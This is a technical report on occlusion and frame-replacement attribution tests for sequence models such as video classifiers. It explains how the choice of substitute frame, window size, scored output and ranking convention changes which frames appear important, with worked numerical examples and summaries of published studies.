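# Occlusion and Frame-Replacement Tests for Sequence Models: Choosing the Substitute and the Limits of the Method

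## What an occlusion test asks of a sequence model

An occlusion test checks which parts of an input a trained model's output depends on. The tester replaces one part of the input with something else, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the replaced part was important to that output, while a change near zero suggests that it was not. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights, which is one reason the same procedure is used in work on images, video and text.

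A sequence model takes an ordered list of elements as input, such as the images of a video, successive sensor readings, thin slices of an audio spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies sound at each moment) or the words of a sentence. In this report, "frame" means any of these elements except a word. The running example is a video classifier that takes 16-frame clips and gives a probability for each action on a fixed list, such as opening or closing a cupboard. Order matters to such a model because a clip of someone opening a cupboard, played in reverse, shows them closing it.

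A tester usually can't just cut a frame out, because few models can accept an input with a piece missing, as Price and Damen (2020) point out in *Play Fair*. Training a separate model for every combination of frames is infeasible for more than a handful of frames (16 frames have 65,535 non-empty combinations). Price and Damen instead built a video model that accepts sequences of varying length. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, objects that the resulting explanation describes the modified model rather than the original. Testers usually leave the model unchanged, keep the clip at its full length and replace the frame with a substitute.

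### The importance score

Let x be the original clip and f(x) the probability that the classifier gives to one chosen class, usually its own top answer. Let S be the set of frames that the tester replaces, and b the substitute, which can be one fixed frame or a rule for making one. Write x(S←b) for the clip in which b stands in every position in S while all other frames stay where they were. The importance score of S is then

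I(S, b) = f(x) − f(x(S←b))

Suppose the classifier gives the original clip a probability of 0.90 for "closing a cupboard". Replacing frame 9 with a black image lowers the probability to 0.55, so frame 9 scores 0.35. Replacing it with a copy of frame 8 lowers the probability only to 0.88, so frame 9 scores 0.02. The score can also be negative. If replacing the frame raises the probability to 0.94, the score is −0.04, which means the frame was lowering the probability of that answer. When S holds a single frame and the tester goes through the clip one frame at a time, the procedure is called leave-one-out. It takes 17 runs for a 16-frame clip, one on the original and one for each replacement.

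Both terms in the subtraction are outputs on complete inputs. "Frame 9 is important" is therefore shorthand for a comparison between the clip with its real frame 9 and the clip with b in that position. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the input values, with weight w for the value x. Replacing x with b lowers the output by w(x − b), so the score depends on the tester's choice of b as well as on the model's weight. If x equals b, the score is zero however large the weight is. In any model, a frame identical to its substitute scores zero. If a clip fades to black and the substitute is a black frame, the black frames at the end must score zero, even if the classifier relies on the fade.

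So the score always measures importance relative to b. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar point about all methods that divide a prediction among its inputs: every such method makes assumptions, and the reference point determines what the inputs are compared to. They want studies to report those assumptions along with the ranking. For an occlusion test, that means at least naming b, since a different substitute can rank the frames differently.

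### From a grey square to whole frames

The procedure comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in different positions to map how the probability changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped steeply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view.

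They concluded that the model does localise objects. The published demonstration uses only three pictures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also shows that the result can depend on what is measured. On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer of the network responded to the lettering on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues used a patch of random pixel values as the substitute instead of grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

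Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language. They erased whole words, single units inside the network, and single dimensions of the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Their score is the rise in the model's loss after the erasure, as a fraction of the original loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the reported numbers only make sense with the sign used here.

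Erasing the word "greatest" from film reviews produced an average score of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in a one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains, and a bidirectional one processes the sentence in both directions. Li and colleagues attributed the LSTMs' higher scores to the gates. The scores are harder to compare across models than this suggests, however, because each is relative to the original loss and grows very large when that loss is close to zero. A more accurate model may have been more certain of more sentences, which would raise its average.

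Their negative scores are perhaps more useful. One reviewer called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance. Erasing "revelatory" cut the loss by 90 percent, so the word had been making the model less likely to predict the correct, negative label. Li and colleagues collected such cases as a form of error analysis and found that many involved a sentiment word whose context cancels or reverses its usual meaning.

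In video, an occlusion can cover time as well as space. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, extended the flat patch through several frames and shaped it with optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves from one frame to the next. This works well for finding which object matters, but rather badly for finding when it matters. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) observe in *REVEX* that a region that follows an object from the first frame to the last receives one score, so every frame gets the same relevance. They prefer a plain box with a limited extent in time, which also works better with cuts and camera movement. A frame-replacement test replaces every pixel of a frame at once, so its score shows how much that moment matters but not where in the picture the evidence lay.

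### Three choices in every removal method

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 variants of this procedure and found that three choices specify each one: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. A feature is any piece of the input that the tester can remove separately, here a frame. In their scheme, the original occlusion test sets a feature to zero, examines the prediction, and summarises the results as the effect of removing each feature on its own.

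The choices are independent, and changing any one of them leads to another established method:

- Keep everything else but draw the replacement from values that could plausibly stand there given the rest of the input, and the result is Prediction Difference Analysis.
- Measure the loss against the true label in place of the prediction, and it is CXPlain.
- Blank out many random selections of regions, then average the output over the runs in which a given region survived, and it is RISE.

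For the clip classifier, each choice, including which output to score, changes what the ranking measures. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, define the score both for the class probability and for the raw number that the network computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. The two can disagree because the probabilities of all classes must add up to one. Replacing a frame may lower the probability of "closing" only because it raised the raw number for "opening". A score based on the loss also measures whether the frame helped the model to be right. On a clip that the classifier gets wrong, a frame can hurt accuracy because it strongly supports the wrong answer.

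Covert and colleagues also put a condition on what counts as removal: the output must no longer depend on what the removed features contained. A black frame meets the condition. A blurred one fails it, since large shapes survive the blur. (Readers who go to their paper should note that their S is the set of features that stay, the reverse of the S used above.)

Two other kinds of method produce rankings that look much like those from occlusion but mean something else. Gradient methods, the first kind, compute how fast the output would change under a tiny change to each input value. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model in which final capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has a far larger gradient, 10 against 1.05.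 But if 100,000 is invested in the first and 1,000 in the second, removing the first reduces the final capital by 105,000 and removing the second reduces it by only 10,000. The order reverses because removal measures the effect of the whole sum compared with nothing, rather than the effect of one more unit.

Attention maps show the weights a model uses to combine information from different positions. Making one does not involve changing the input or measuring a change in the output, so a high weight is at best indirect evidence that a frame mattered. Wijayasingha put frames back into clips in the orders recommended by various methods and measured how quickly the predicted class recovered its probability. On both transformers in the study, ordering frames by attention weight did worse than ordering them at random. However, this measure is itself a replacement test, so it favours methods that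 also work by replacing frames.

### Necessary frames and sufficient frames

A set of frames is necessary to a prediction if the prediction fails when the tester replaces that set. It is sufficient if the prediction survives when the tester replaces everything else. A frame can have one property without the other. Suppose that the class is "archery" and that the bow is visible only in frames 12 and 13, which are nearly identical. If the tester replaces either one, the other still shows the bow, so the probability hardly changes and both frames score close to zero. Neither is necessary, yet either might be sufficient. For the class "closing a cupboard", suppose that a single frame shows the door open and a single later frame shows it shut. The classifier may need both, in which case each frame is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

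Leave-one-out tests only for necessity, one frame at a time. Wijayasingha tests for sufficiency instead, and counts a set of frames as sufficient when

(f(x) − f(x(R←b))) / f(x) ≤ τ

where R is the rest of the clip and τ is the largest relative drop in probability that the tester will tolerate. For one clip of the action "approaching something with your camera", two frames were enough, one with the object at a distance and one with it closer. The study also found that a clip can contain several sets with no frame in common, each of them sufficient, which a list of single-frame scores does not reveal. Sufficiency is as relative to the substitute as necessity is. Wijayasingha fills each gap with the nearest earlier frame that remains, or with the nearest later one if there is none, so a single retained frame becomes a still picture that lasts the whole clip. With black frames as the substitute,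 the same retained frame would be a brief flash in the dark, and the classifier might well respond differently.

Necessity is also specific to one trained model, so an input that the model needs may not be necessary for the task. When Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated the scores on almost every task. They then removed that dimension and retrained the model. Another dimension now scored highest, and performance did not drop. The other dimensions had contained enough information for the tasks, even though the first model relied on dimension 31.

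Leave-one-out measures what a frame adds when the other 15 are present, while testing a frame by itself measures what it adds when they are all absent. There are thousands of combinations in between, and the Shapley value accounts for all of them by averaging the frame's contribution over every order in which the frames could join the clip. The computation this takes grows very quickly with the number of frames. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Price and Damen applied it to action classifiers and found both supporting frames and distracting ones, which lower the score of the correct class. On a clip of someone closing a cupboard, the highest values went to the first frame, where the door is open, and to the frame where the door has just shut. Two gradient-based methods picked out only the first frame.

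## Running the test: what to mask, what to score, how to rank

A frame-replacement test turns a clip into a ranked list in six steps:

1. Divide the clip into units, each of which the tester will replace as a whole. Units may overlap.
2. Run the model on the original clip and store the output.
3. Replace one unit with the substitute, leave everything else in place, and run the model again.
4. Subtract the new output from the stored one. The difference is the unit's importance score.
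5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other unit.
6. Convert the unit scores into frame scores if the units are not single frames, and sort them.

With any substitute, the ranking also depends on the size and shape of the masked units, which output the tester scores, and how the tester ranks negative scores.

### Frames and windows

The simplest unit to mask is a single frame. Testers also mask windows of several consecutive frames, mainly because masking one frame can understate its importance when its neighbours are nearly identical. A window has a length w and a stride s, the number of frames it moves between runs. In a clip of T frames, it has (T − w)/s + 1 positions, rounded down. A four-frame window with a stride of two has seven positions in a 16-frame clip, covering frames 1–4, 3–6 and so on up to 13–16.

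If the stride is shorter than the window, most frames lie in more than one window. The tester can give each frame the average score of the windows that contain it. Adding the scores instead would bias the ranking against the ends of the clip, because frames 1, 2, 15 and 16 each lie in only one window and the others lie in two.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of detecting depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses a window that covers 50 samples of one channel and moves 25 samples at a time. It describes the length as a compromise, since a very long window blurs where the evidence is, while a very short one may not disturb a long pattern enough to affect the model.

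Window length can change the ranking as well as its resolution. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey patches of different sizes, and only the larger patches produced a map that focused on the main subject. They attribute this to the network's non-linearity, because of which the effect of removing several features together is not the sum of their separate effects. To measure this, they removed random sets of n features and correlated the change in output with the sum of the individual scores. For one-at-a-time occlusion, the correlation is perfect at n = 1 by construction, and it fell as n grew, though hardly at all in a shallow sentiment model that behaved almost linearly. They concluded that scores for single features are good at finding the few most important ones, but other methods better capture the combined effect of many features.

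The scores of individual parts sometimes add up to roughly the score of the whole. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) removed sentences and paragraphs from documents a language model was using to answer questions, and found that a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The paper also notes that only a few passages usually matter in such tasks, and when one sentence has nearly all the influence in its paragraph, the two figures are bound to be close. The sum may be less accurate for a video in which the evidence is spread over many frames.

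A tester who doesn't want to fix the window length in advance can search for it. The method in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) assumes that a feature matters mainly within one unbroken stretch of time. A binary search finds the longest stretch at the start of the sequence that has little effect when altered, and then the longest such stretch at the end. The important window is what remains in the middle. If the assumption is wrong, the window can include frames that don't matter. For example, if a classifier relies on one frame with the cupboard open and a much later one with it shut, the window will include both frames and everything in between.

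### Units that follow the data

Video testers use space-time blocks, which cover a rectangle of pixels over several frames, to find where in the picture the evidence lay. A fixed block works badly when the object moves. If a skateboarder crosses the picture from left to right, a block at the left edge covers the skateboarder in the first few frames and only background after that. No block hides the skateboarder for long, so the model can still recognise the action, and every block gets a low score.

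In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues build masks that follow movement. They place 196 anchor points on the first frame, eight pixels apart, and centre a 16-by-16-pixel square on each. They use optical flow to find each anchor's position in the next frame, draw the square again there, and repeat this up to frame 16. The stacked squares form a curved tube, which ends early if its anchor leaves the picture. They then merge each tube with the tubes that move most like it, so that one mask can cover a whole person.

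On clips with hand-drawn boxes around the people, the highest point of the resulting map fell on or near the person in 73.3 percent of cases for one network and 78.5 percent for another. With a fixed block, the figures were 65.9 and 72.0 percent. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found the reverse, 40 percent for a fixed block and 27 percent for merged tubes, but they used other networks and only 30 clips. Neither result shows which unit better reflects what the model uses, since a model may rely on something outside the box. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket instead of the bowler, and the wicket seems a reasonable basis for the prediction. Tracking also works poorly for anything absent from the first frame. When a person entered one clip late, the tracked regions merged into a single large one around them.

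Gaya-Morey and colleagues mostly used supervoxels, groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour that extend over several frames. The SLIC algorithm forms them by clustering pixels by colour and position, here into about 200 regions per clip. Supervoxels tend to follow the outlines of objects, which a grid cuts through. When the team replaced one region at a time, supervoxels did better than blocks on all three networks, judged by how the output changed as regions were deleted or restored in order of rank. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of region shape, because the blocks also overlapped and there were 1,183 of them.

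The number of regions replaced at once made a larger difference. Replacing all but one supervoxel gave the worst results. Repeatedly replacing about half of them at random and fitting a linear model to the outputs gave the best results of any method in the comparison, although it took five times as many runs as replacing them one by one.

For a one-dimensional signal, a unit that follows the data is a segment containing one complete pattern. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a heartbeat recording, where the diagnosis depends on a sharp spike called the QRS complex. Replacing single time steps damages the spike in scattered places, and dividing the signal into equal lengths may cut it in two. The method learns a small set of shapelets, short patterns that help tell the classes apart, and measures how similar each one is to the signal at every position. It then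 turns the similarities into weights that add up to one across the shapelets at each time step. The time steps where a shapelet's weight exceeds a threshold form one unit. *ShapeX* scores these units with Shapley values instead of leave-one-out.

Elaborate segments may not usually be worth the trouble. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a signal, on five datasets and with four classifiers, also using Shapley values. The number of segments mattered more than the method of division, and equal-length segments did better than most alternatives. Some pairs of dataset and classifier were exceptions. Shapelets were not among the eight methods, so the study doesn't directly contradict Huang and colleagues. Still, equal-length segments are a sensible starting point,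 and varying their number is an easy check.

If segments differ in length, the tester must also decide how to assign segment scores to individual frames. Suppose a 12-frame segment scores 0.36 and a two-frame segment scores 0.20. If every frame gets its segment's full score, the frames in the longer segment rank first. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide each segment's score by its length, which gives 0.03 and 0.10 per frame and reverses the order. This division improved the ranking in the vast majority of their experiments.

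### Logits, probabilities and errors

A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a class probability. With two classes, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) does the conversion. It is steep near zero and almost flat for large z. Suppose that replacing a frame lowers the logit by 3 in each of two clips. If the first clip's logit was 10, its probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.99909, a drop of about 0.001. If the second clip's logit was 3, its probability falls from 0.953 to 0.500, a drop of about 0.45. Scored by the drop in probability, the second replacement has an effect about 500 times larger, even though the logit changed by the same amount.

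If there are only two classes, this saturation doesn't change the order of frames within one clip. Every frame is compared with the same original output, and the sigmoid preserves order, so the replacement that gives the lowest logit also gives the lowest probability. But saturation distorts comparisons and averages across clips, because clips on which the model was very confident hardly count. Rounding errors or a randomly drawn substitute can also more easily reorder scores squeezed into such a narrow range.

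With more classes, even the order within a clip can change. Suppose the logits are 5 for "closing" and 2 for "opening", and that all other classes are negligible:

| Clip | Logit, closing | Logit, opening | Probability, closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Frame A replaced | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Frame B replaced | 5 | 4.5 | 0.62 |

Frame A ranks first when frames are scored by the logit for "closing", but scoring by probability puts frame B first and gives frame A a negative score. This is because frame A supports "closing" but supports "opening" even more, while frame B helps to rule "opening" out. A tester who wants to know why the model chose one class over the other can score frames by the difference between the two logits, which agrees with the probabilities here and doesn't saturate.

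Liu and colleagues score the log probability that the language model assigns to its original response. The probability of a long response is a product of many factors and is usually tiny, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. But the score still saturates at the top of the scale. In the two-class example, the drops in log probability are about 0.0009 and 0.64.

A score for one class also misses changes among the others. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "closing", 0.08 to "opening" and 0.02 to "wiping", and replacing a frame swaps the last two probabilities. The score for "closing" is zero because its probability hasn't changed. A divergence compares the whole distributions. The most common one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all classes, where p is the original probability and q the new one. In this example it is about 0.08. It is never negative,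 so it shows that a frame mattered but not which classes the frame made more likely.

For a regression model, which outputs a quantity such as a temperature, the tester can score either the prediction or its error. Suppose the true value is 20, the model predicts 22, and replacing a frame lowers the prediction to 20. The frame raised the prediction by 2, so it was important to the output, but it also made the prediction worse. Because a lower error is better, a tester who scores error has to reverse the subtraction, taking the error after replacement minus the original error, for a positive score to mean that the frame helped.

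### Negative scores

A negative score can mean that the original frame was evidence against the class, but it can also mean that the substitute may look like evidence for the class. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Ancona and colleagues found evidence against the correct class in a handwritten digit, where removing some of the pixels raised the output.

Suppose three frames score 0.35, −0.30 and 0.02. The frame that scores −0.30 ranks last by signed score and second by absolute value, and it looks irrelevant if the tester sets negative scores to zero. All three conventions are in use. Ranking by signed score is suited to finding supporting evidence, and ranking by absolute value to finding anything that influenced the output.

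The EEG study takes absolute values before averaging over time, patients and test rounds. This prevents supporting and opposing evidence from cancelling out, but it also prevents random fluctuations from cancelling out, so a channel whose scores vary erratically around zero can look important. Averaging the signed scores as well would reveal such a channel.

### Effects that travel through time

A recurrent model reads one frame at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, the hidden state. At step t it computes the new state from the old one and the current frame:

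h(t) = g(h(t − 1), x(t))

Replacing frame k changes h(k) and, through it, can change every later state, but no earlier ones. If the tester scores the output at step 10, frames 11 to 16 will therefore always score zero.

Many recurrent classifiers produce their output at the last step. Information from frame 1 then passes through 15 further updates, while information from frame 16 passes through none. If the model gradually loses older information, early frames score lower than late ones with the same content. This difference is a real property of the model, but it doesn't show that the early part of the action was less informative.

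Averaging the outputs of all steps creates the opposite bias. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* uses a recurrent video model that averages its class probabilities over 16 steps. Frame 1 can affect all 16 probabilities, but frame 16 can affect only the last. Since a probability can't fall by more than 1, replacing frame 16 can lower the average by at most 1/16 (0.0625), while replacing frame 1 can lower it by more.

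To separate a frame's content from its position, the tester can record the output at every step and compute

I(k, t) = f(t, x) − f(t, x(k←b))

where f(t, x) is the output at step t. For a 16-frame clip this gives 136 scores with t ≥ k, from the same 17 runs. They show when the effect of a frame begins and how long it lasts, and they allow a fairer comparison of early and late frames, for example by looking at the output two steps after each.

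Position can still matter in models that process the whole clip at once, even though they don't have this one-way flow. A filter that slides over time usually covers the first and last frames fewer times than the middle ones. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also mention work by Anders and colleagues (2018) on systematic imbalances in video explanations, including a "border" effect.

### Counting the runs

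The cost of a test depends mainly on the number of forward passes, that is, runs of the model from input to output. For a 16-frame clip with one fixed substitute, the counts are:

| What the tester replaces | Altered clips | Forward passes, with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Each single frame | 16 | 17 |
| Four-frame windows, stride 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Four-frame windows, stride 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Every pair of frames | 120 | 121 |
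| Every unbroken window of any length | 136 | 137 |

Drawing several random substitutes for each position multiplies the number of altered clips by the number of substitutes. Space-time blocks require much more computation. Uchiyama and colleagues compared their tubes with blocks of eight frames by 16 by 16 pixels, moved two frames or eight pixels at a time, which gives 845 positions on clips of 112 by 112 pixels. The blocks took 4.8 seconds per clip, compared with 0.7 seconds for the 196 tubes.

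The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) reports that processing features in parallel shortens the run time of a method that scales linearly with window size.

Much of the computation is also repeated from run to run. Replacing frame 9 in a recurrent model leaves the first eight hidden states unchanged, so the model can start from the stored eighth state. Testing all 16 frames then takes 136 state updates instead of 256. Liu and colleagues apply the same principle to left-to-right language models by storing the intermediate results for the text before the removed passage. This roughly halves the computation and changes the scores only by rounding.

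Their other ways to speed up the test are approximate. One is to test whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. For a 16-frame clip, this could mean testing four windows of four frames and then the four frames of the top window, which takes nine passes instead of 17. However, a supporting frame and a distracting one in the same window could cancel out, so that neither is tested alone. Another way is to run a smaller model from the same family on the large model's response. Combined, these measures made the test in some cases at least 300 times faster, but a small model's scores are evidence about the large one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

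### Estimating scores from a gradient

A gradient can also serve as a cheap estimate of the occlusion score. If the replacement is a small change, the score is approximately

I(S, b) ≈ ∇f(x) · (x − x(S←b))

where ∇f(x) is the gradient and the dot means multiplying matching values and adding up the results. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient, and every score then takes only simple arithmetic. If the substitute is random, its average value is all that the formula needs, so extra draws cost nothing but also add no information.

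Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, measured what this shortcut costs in accuracy. Their model reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids and predicts properties such as how much of it is aromatic. To change a property, they pick the 5 percent of positions that most push it the wrong way, mask them, and let the model fill them in again. They tried this on 50 proteins and 14 properties, with different ways of picking the positions:

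| How the positions were picked | Average change in the intended direction |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, one position at a time | 0.0459 |
| Gradient times (input − mask) | 0.0435 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0313 |
| At random | 0.0218 |
| Size of the gradient, ignoring sign | 0.0187 |

The approximation lost about 5 percent of the effect and was around 100 times faster. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the size of the gradient did worse than chance because it ignores whether a position raises or lowers the property. Conditions were favourable, though, because the model had seen masks throughout its training, when its designers had also added noise to make such estimates more reliable. The experiment also tests whether the chosen positions are useful, and they can be useful even if the full rankings disagree.

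The results for video are less encouraging. When Uchiyama and colleagues replaced the actual masked runs with a gradient approximation, the time per clip fell only from 0.73 to 0.44 seconds, and the maps became worse at predicting how the output would respond to deleting or restoring pixels, even with a correction for masks with unusually large effects. Replacing a whole frame is a larger change, so the approximation is even less likely to hold.

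The formula is linear, so a window's score always equals the sum of its frames' scores, which misses the combined effects that make windows worth testing. It also underestimates drops in probability under saturation. When the logit falls from 10 to 7, the gradient of the probability gives a drop of 0.00014 instead of 0.00087. When the logit falls from 3 to 0, it gives 0.14 instead of 0.45. Taking the gradient of the logit avoids the saturation error.

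A gradient can still be useful for shortlisting frames to test. Liu and colleagues use small models similarly, discarding the passages that score low on the small model and running the real test on the rest. With gradients, the risk is that a frame whose estimated score is wrongly close to zero will never be tested.

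## Blank, mean, median, noisy and blurred frames as substitutes

A change of substitute can reverse a ranking even when the model is very simple. Suppose that each frame is a single number and that the model's output is twice frame 1, plus frame 2, plus frame 3. For the input (5, 8, 1), the output is 10 + 8 + 1 = 19. Replacing one frame at a time, first with zero and then with 5, the median of the three values, gives these scores:

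| Substitute | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Order by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 (median) | 0 | 3 | −4 | 3, 2, 1 |

Frame 3 moves from last place to first, although both rows use the same model and input. Ranking by signed score also changes the order, but less drastically, with frame 2 now first, followed by frames 1 and 3.

### How the substitute enters the score

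In a weighted sum, frame i scores wᵢ(xᵢ − b), its weight times the difference between its value and the substitute's value b. Raising b by 1 lowers the score of frame 1 by 2 and the scores of the other frames by 1. Frames 1 and 2 tie at b = 2, where 2(5 − b) = 8 − b. Frame 1 has the higher signed score below that value, and frame 2 has the higher one above it. Any two frames with different weights tie at exactly one value of b, so a tester who can choose b freely can put either of them ahead. Frames 2 and 3 have the same weight, so their signed order never changes.

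Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that saying frame i contributes wᵢxᵢ to a weighted sum assumes a substitute of zero. (They call the substitute a "baseline.") In a neural network the weights aren't fixed, because the effect of one frame depends on the others. The substitute can therefore also change how the model uses the remaining frames.

A frame identical to its substitute always scores zero. Similarly, a black substitute hardly alters the dark areas of a picture, so the test can miss their importance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero. With a substitute of zero, the reading gets no importance, even though such a level would be fatal.

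Their article is about integrated gradients, a method that moves the whole input gradually from the substitute to its real values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by (x − b). It therefore also gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its substitute. One remedy they tried is to give each pixel the valid value farthest from its own. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of 200 becomes 0 and a pixel of 100 becomes 255. No pixel then matches its substitute, but the result is a crude negative of the picture and still contains much of its information. For an occlusion test, it's simpler to run it twice, once with black frames and once with white, since no pixel can equal both.

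### Different substitutes, different questions

Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the substitute can matter in practice. They trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. From a map of one year's surface temperatures, it predicts the global average temperature with chance variation, such as El Niño, removed. For a simulated map of 2022 the prediction was 15.4°C. They then divided the difference between this prediction and the output on a substitute map among the points of the map:

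| Substitute map | Output on it | Difference to explain | Where most of the importance lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mid-latitude land and oceans, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, above all the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the same two oceans |

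The first row explains why the planet isn't at freezing point, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas are very important to the second question but not to the first. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same substitute, so the substitute mattered far more than the method in this case. This result comes from only one network and one map, and the authors suspect the methods agreed because the task is close to linear.

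They also argue that a classifier needs only one substitute, because its classes already supply the comparison. That substitute should contain no information, meaning the model gives every class about the same probability. A tester can check this by running the model on a clip made entirely of substitute frames. But a frame that passes the check may still not be neutral when it replaces a single frame. For example, one black frame among 15 real ones looks like a cut, even if the classifier gives every class about the same probability on 16 black frames.

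For one frame of the cupboard clip, the common substitutes correspond to these questions:

| Substitute | Question |
|---|---|
| Black frame | How does the output change if the picture goes dark at this moment? |
| Flat frame in an average colour | How does it change if the picture loses its content but keeps a typical brightness? |
| Mean of the clip | Does it matter how this frame differs from the clip's average picture? |
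| Median of the clip | Does it matter what is different in this frame from most of the clip? |
| Random noise | How does the output change if static interrupts the picture? |
| Blurred copy | Does the fine detail matter, given the layout and colours? |

### Blank frames and the meaning of zero

A black frame removes everything visible in the original and leaves only the empty time slot. It also adds a sudden cut to darkness and another back. A classifier might treat these cuts as an edit or a light going out, and in ultrasound a black region can itself be a signal.

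Black is nevertheless a common choice. *MoCKEFA* (2026), a method for explaining video models, uses all-zero frames and copies of neighbouring frames as substitutes. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list black, grey and the average colour of the covered region. Filling each frame with its own average colour preserves changes in brightness between frames, so a classifier that relies on a fade to black could still detect the fade.

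An average colour taken from the whole dataset avoids this problem. Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, chose it because black or grey frames take the input away from what the model saw in training, while having another model paint in plausible content is expensive. They tested video detectors on surgical scenes and on the body positions of dairy cows. One kind of detector stacks all the frames as if they were extra colour channels of a single image, and the other applies filters that extend through time. The correct answer always refers to the last frame. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as follows:

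| Frames replaced | Surgery, stacked | Surgery, through time | Cows, stacked | Cows, through time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| The last one | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| All but the last | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |

Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the stacked detectors depend on the last frame, while the others can use earlier frames to recover some of what is missing. The second row supports this. The zero in the third row is harder to interpret, because the last frame was intact. When the researchers shuffled the 19 earlier frames instead of replacing them, the same detector scored 0.809. It may depend on the content of those frames, regardless of their order, or 19 identical flat frames may disrupt it. Repeating the test with a different substitute would help decide between these explanations.

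The meaning of a zero substitute depends on the stage at which the tester inserts it. Before training, developers often normalise the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zeros inserted into a video before this step are black, while zeros inserted after it have the average colour. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that in climate data expressed as standardised anomalies, which measure departures from the long-term average, a zero input stands for the normal climate. Testers should therefore report the stage at which they inserted the zeros.

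Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, argue that the absence of a feature isn't well defined for time series in general. Suppose an appliance draws 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 watts in five successive steps. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the normalised values are −0.5 four times and then 2. Replacing a step when the appliance was off with a normalised value of zero makes it appear to draw 2 watts, so steps in which nothing happened can get scores well away from zero.

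In a dataset of household appliances, Rezaei and Liu found artefacts of this kind in the stretches with no signal. The artefacts disappeared when they shifted each series so that its lowest value was zero. Using the lowest value as the substitute in an occlusion test has a similar effect.

The lowest value works as a substitute for power consumption or counts of events, where it means that nothing is happening. In a heartbeat recording, inactivity looks like a steady level, which may be anywhere on the scale. Rezaei and Liu suggest working with the differences between successive values, because a zero difference means that nothing changed. For the series 3, 3, 7, 7, keeping the first value and then taking differences gives 3, 0, 4, 0. If the tester replaces the 4 with zero and converts back, the series becomes 3, 3, 3, 3. This removes the jump but also changes every later value, so the test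 measures the importance of the change rather than of a single time step.

On artificial series with a small telltale pattern on top of large drifts, occlusion missed the pattern in the original values but found it in the differences. Rezaei and Liu generally prefer explanations that concentrate on a few time steps because such explanations are easier to read, though not necessarily more accurate.

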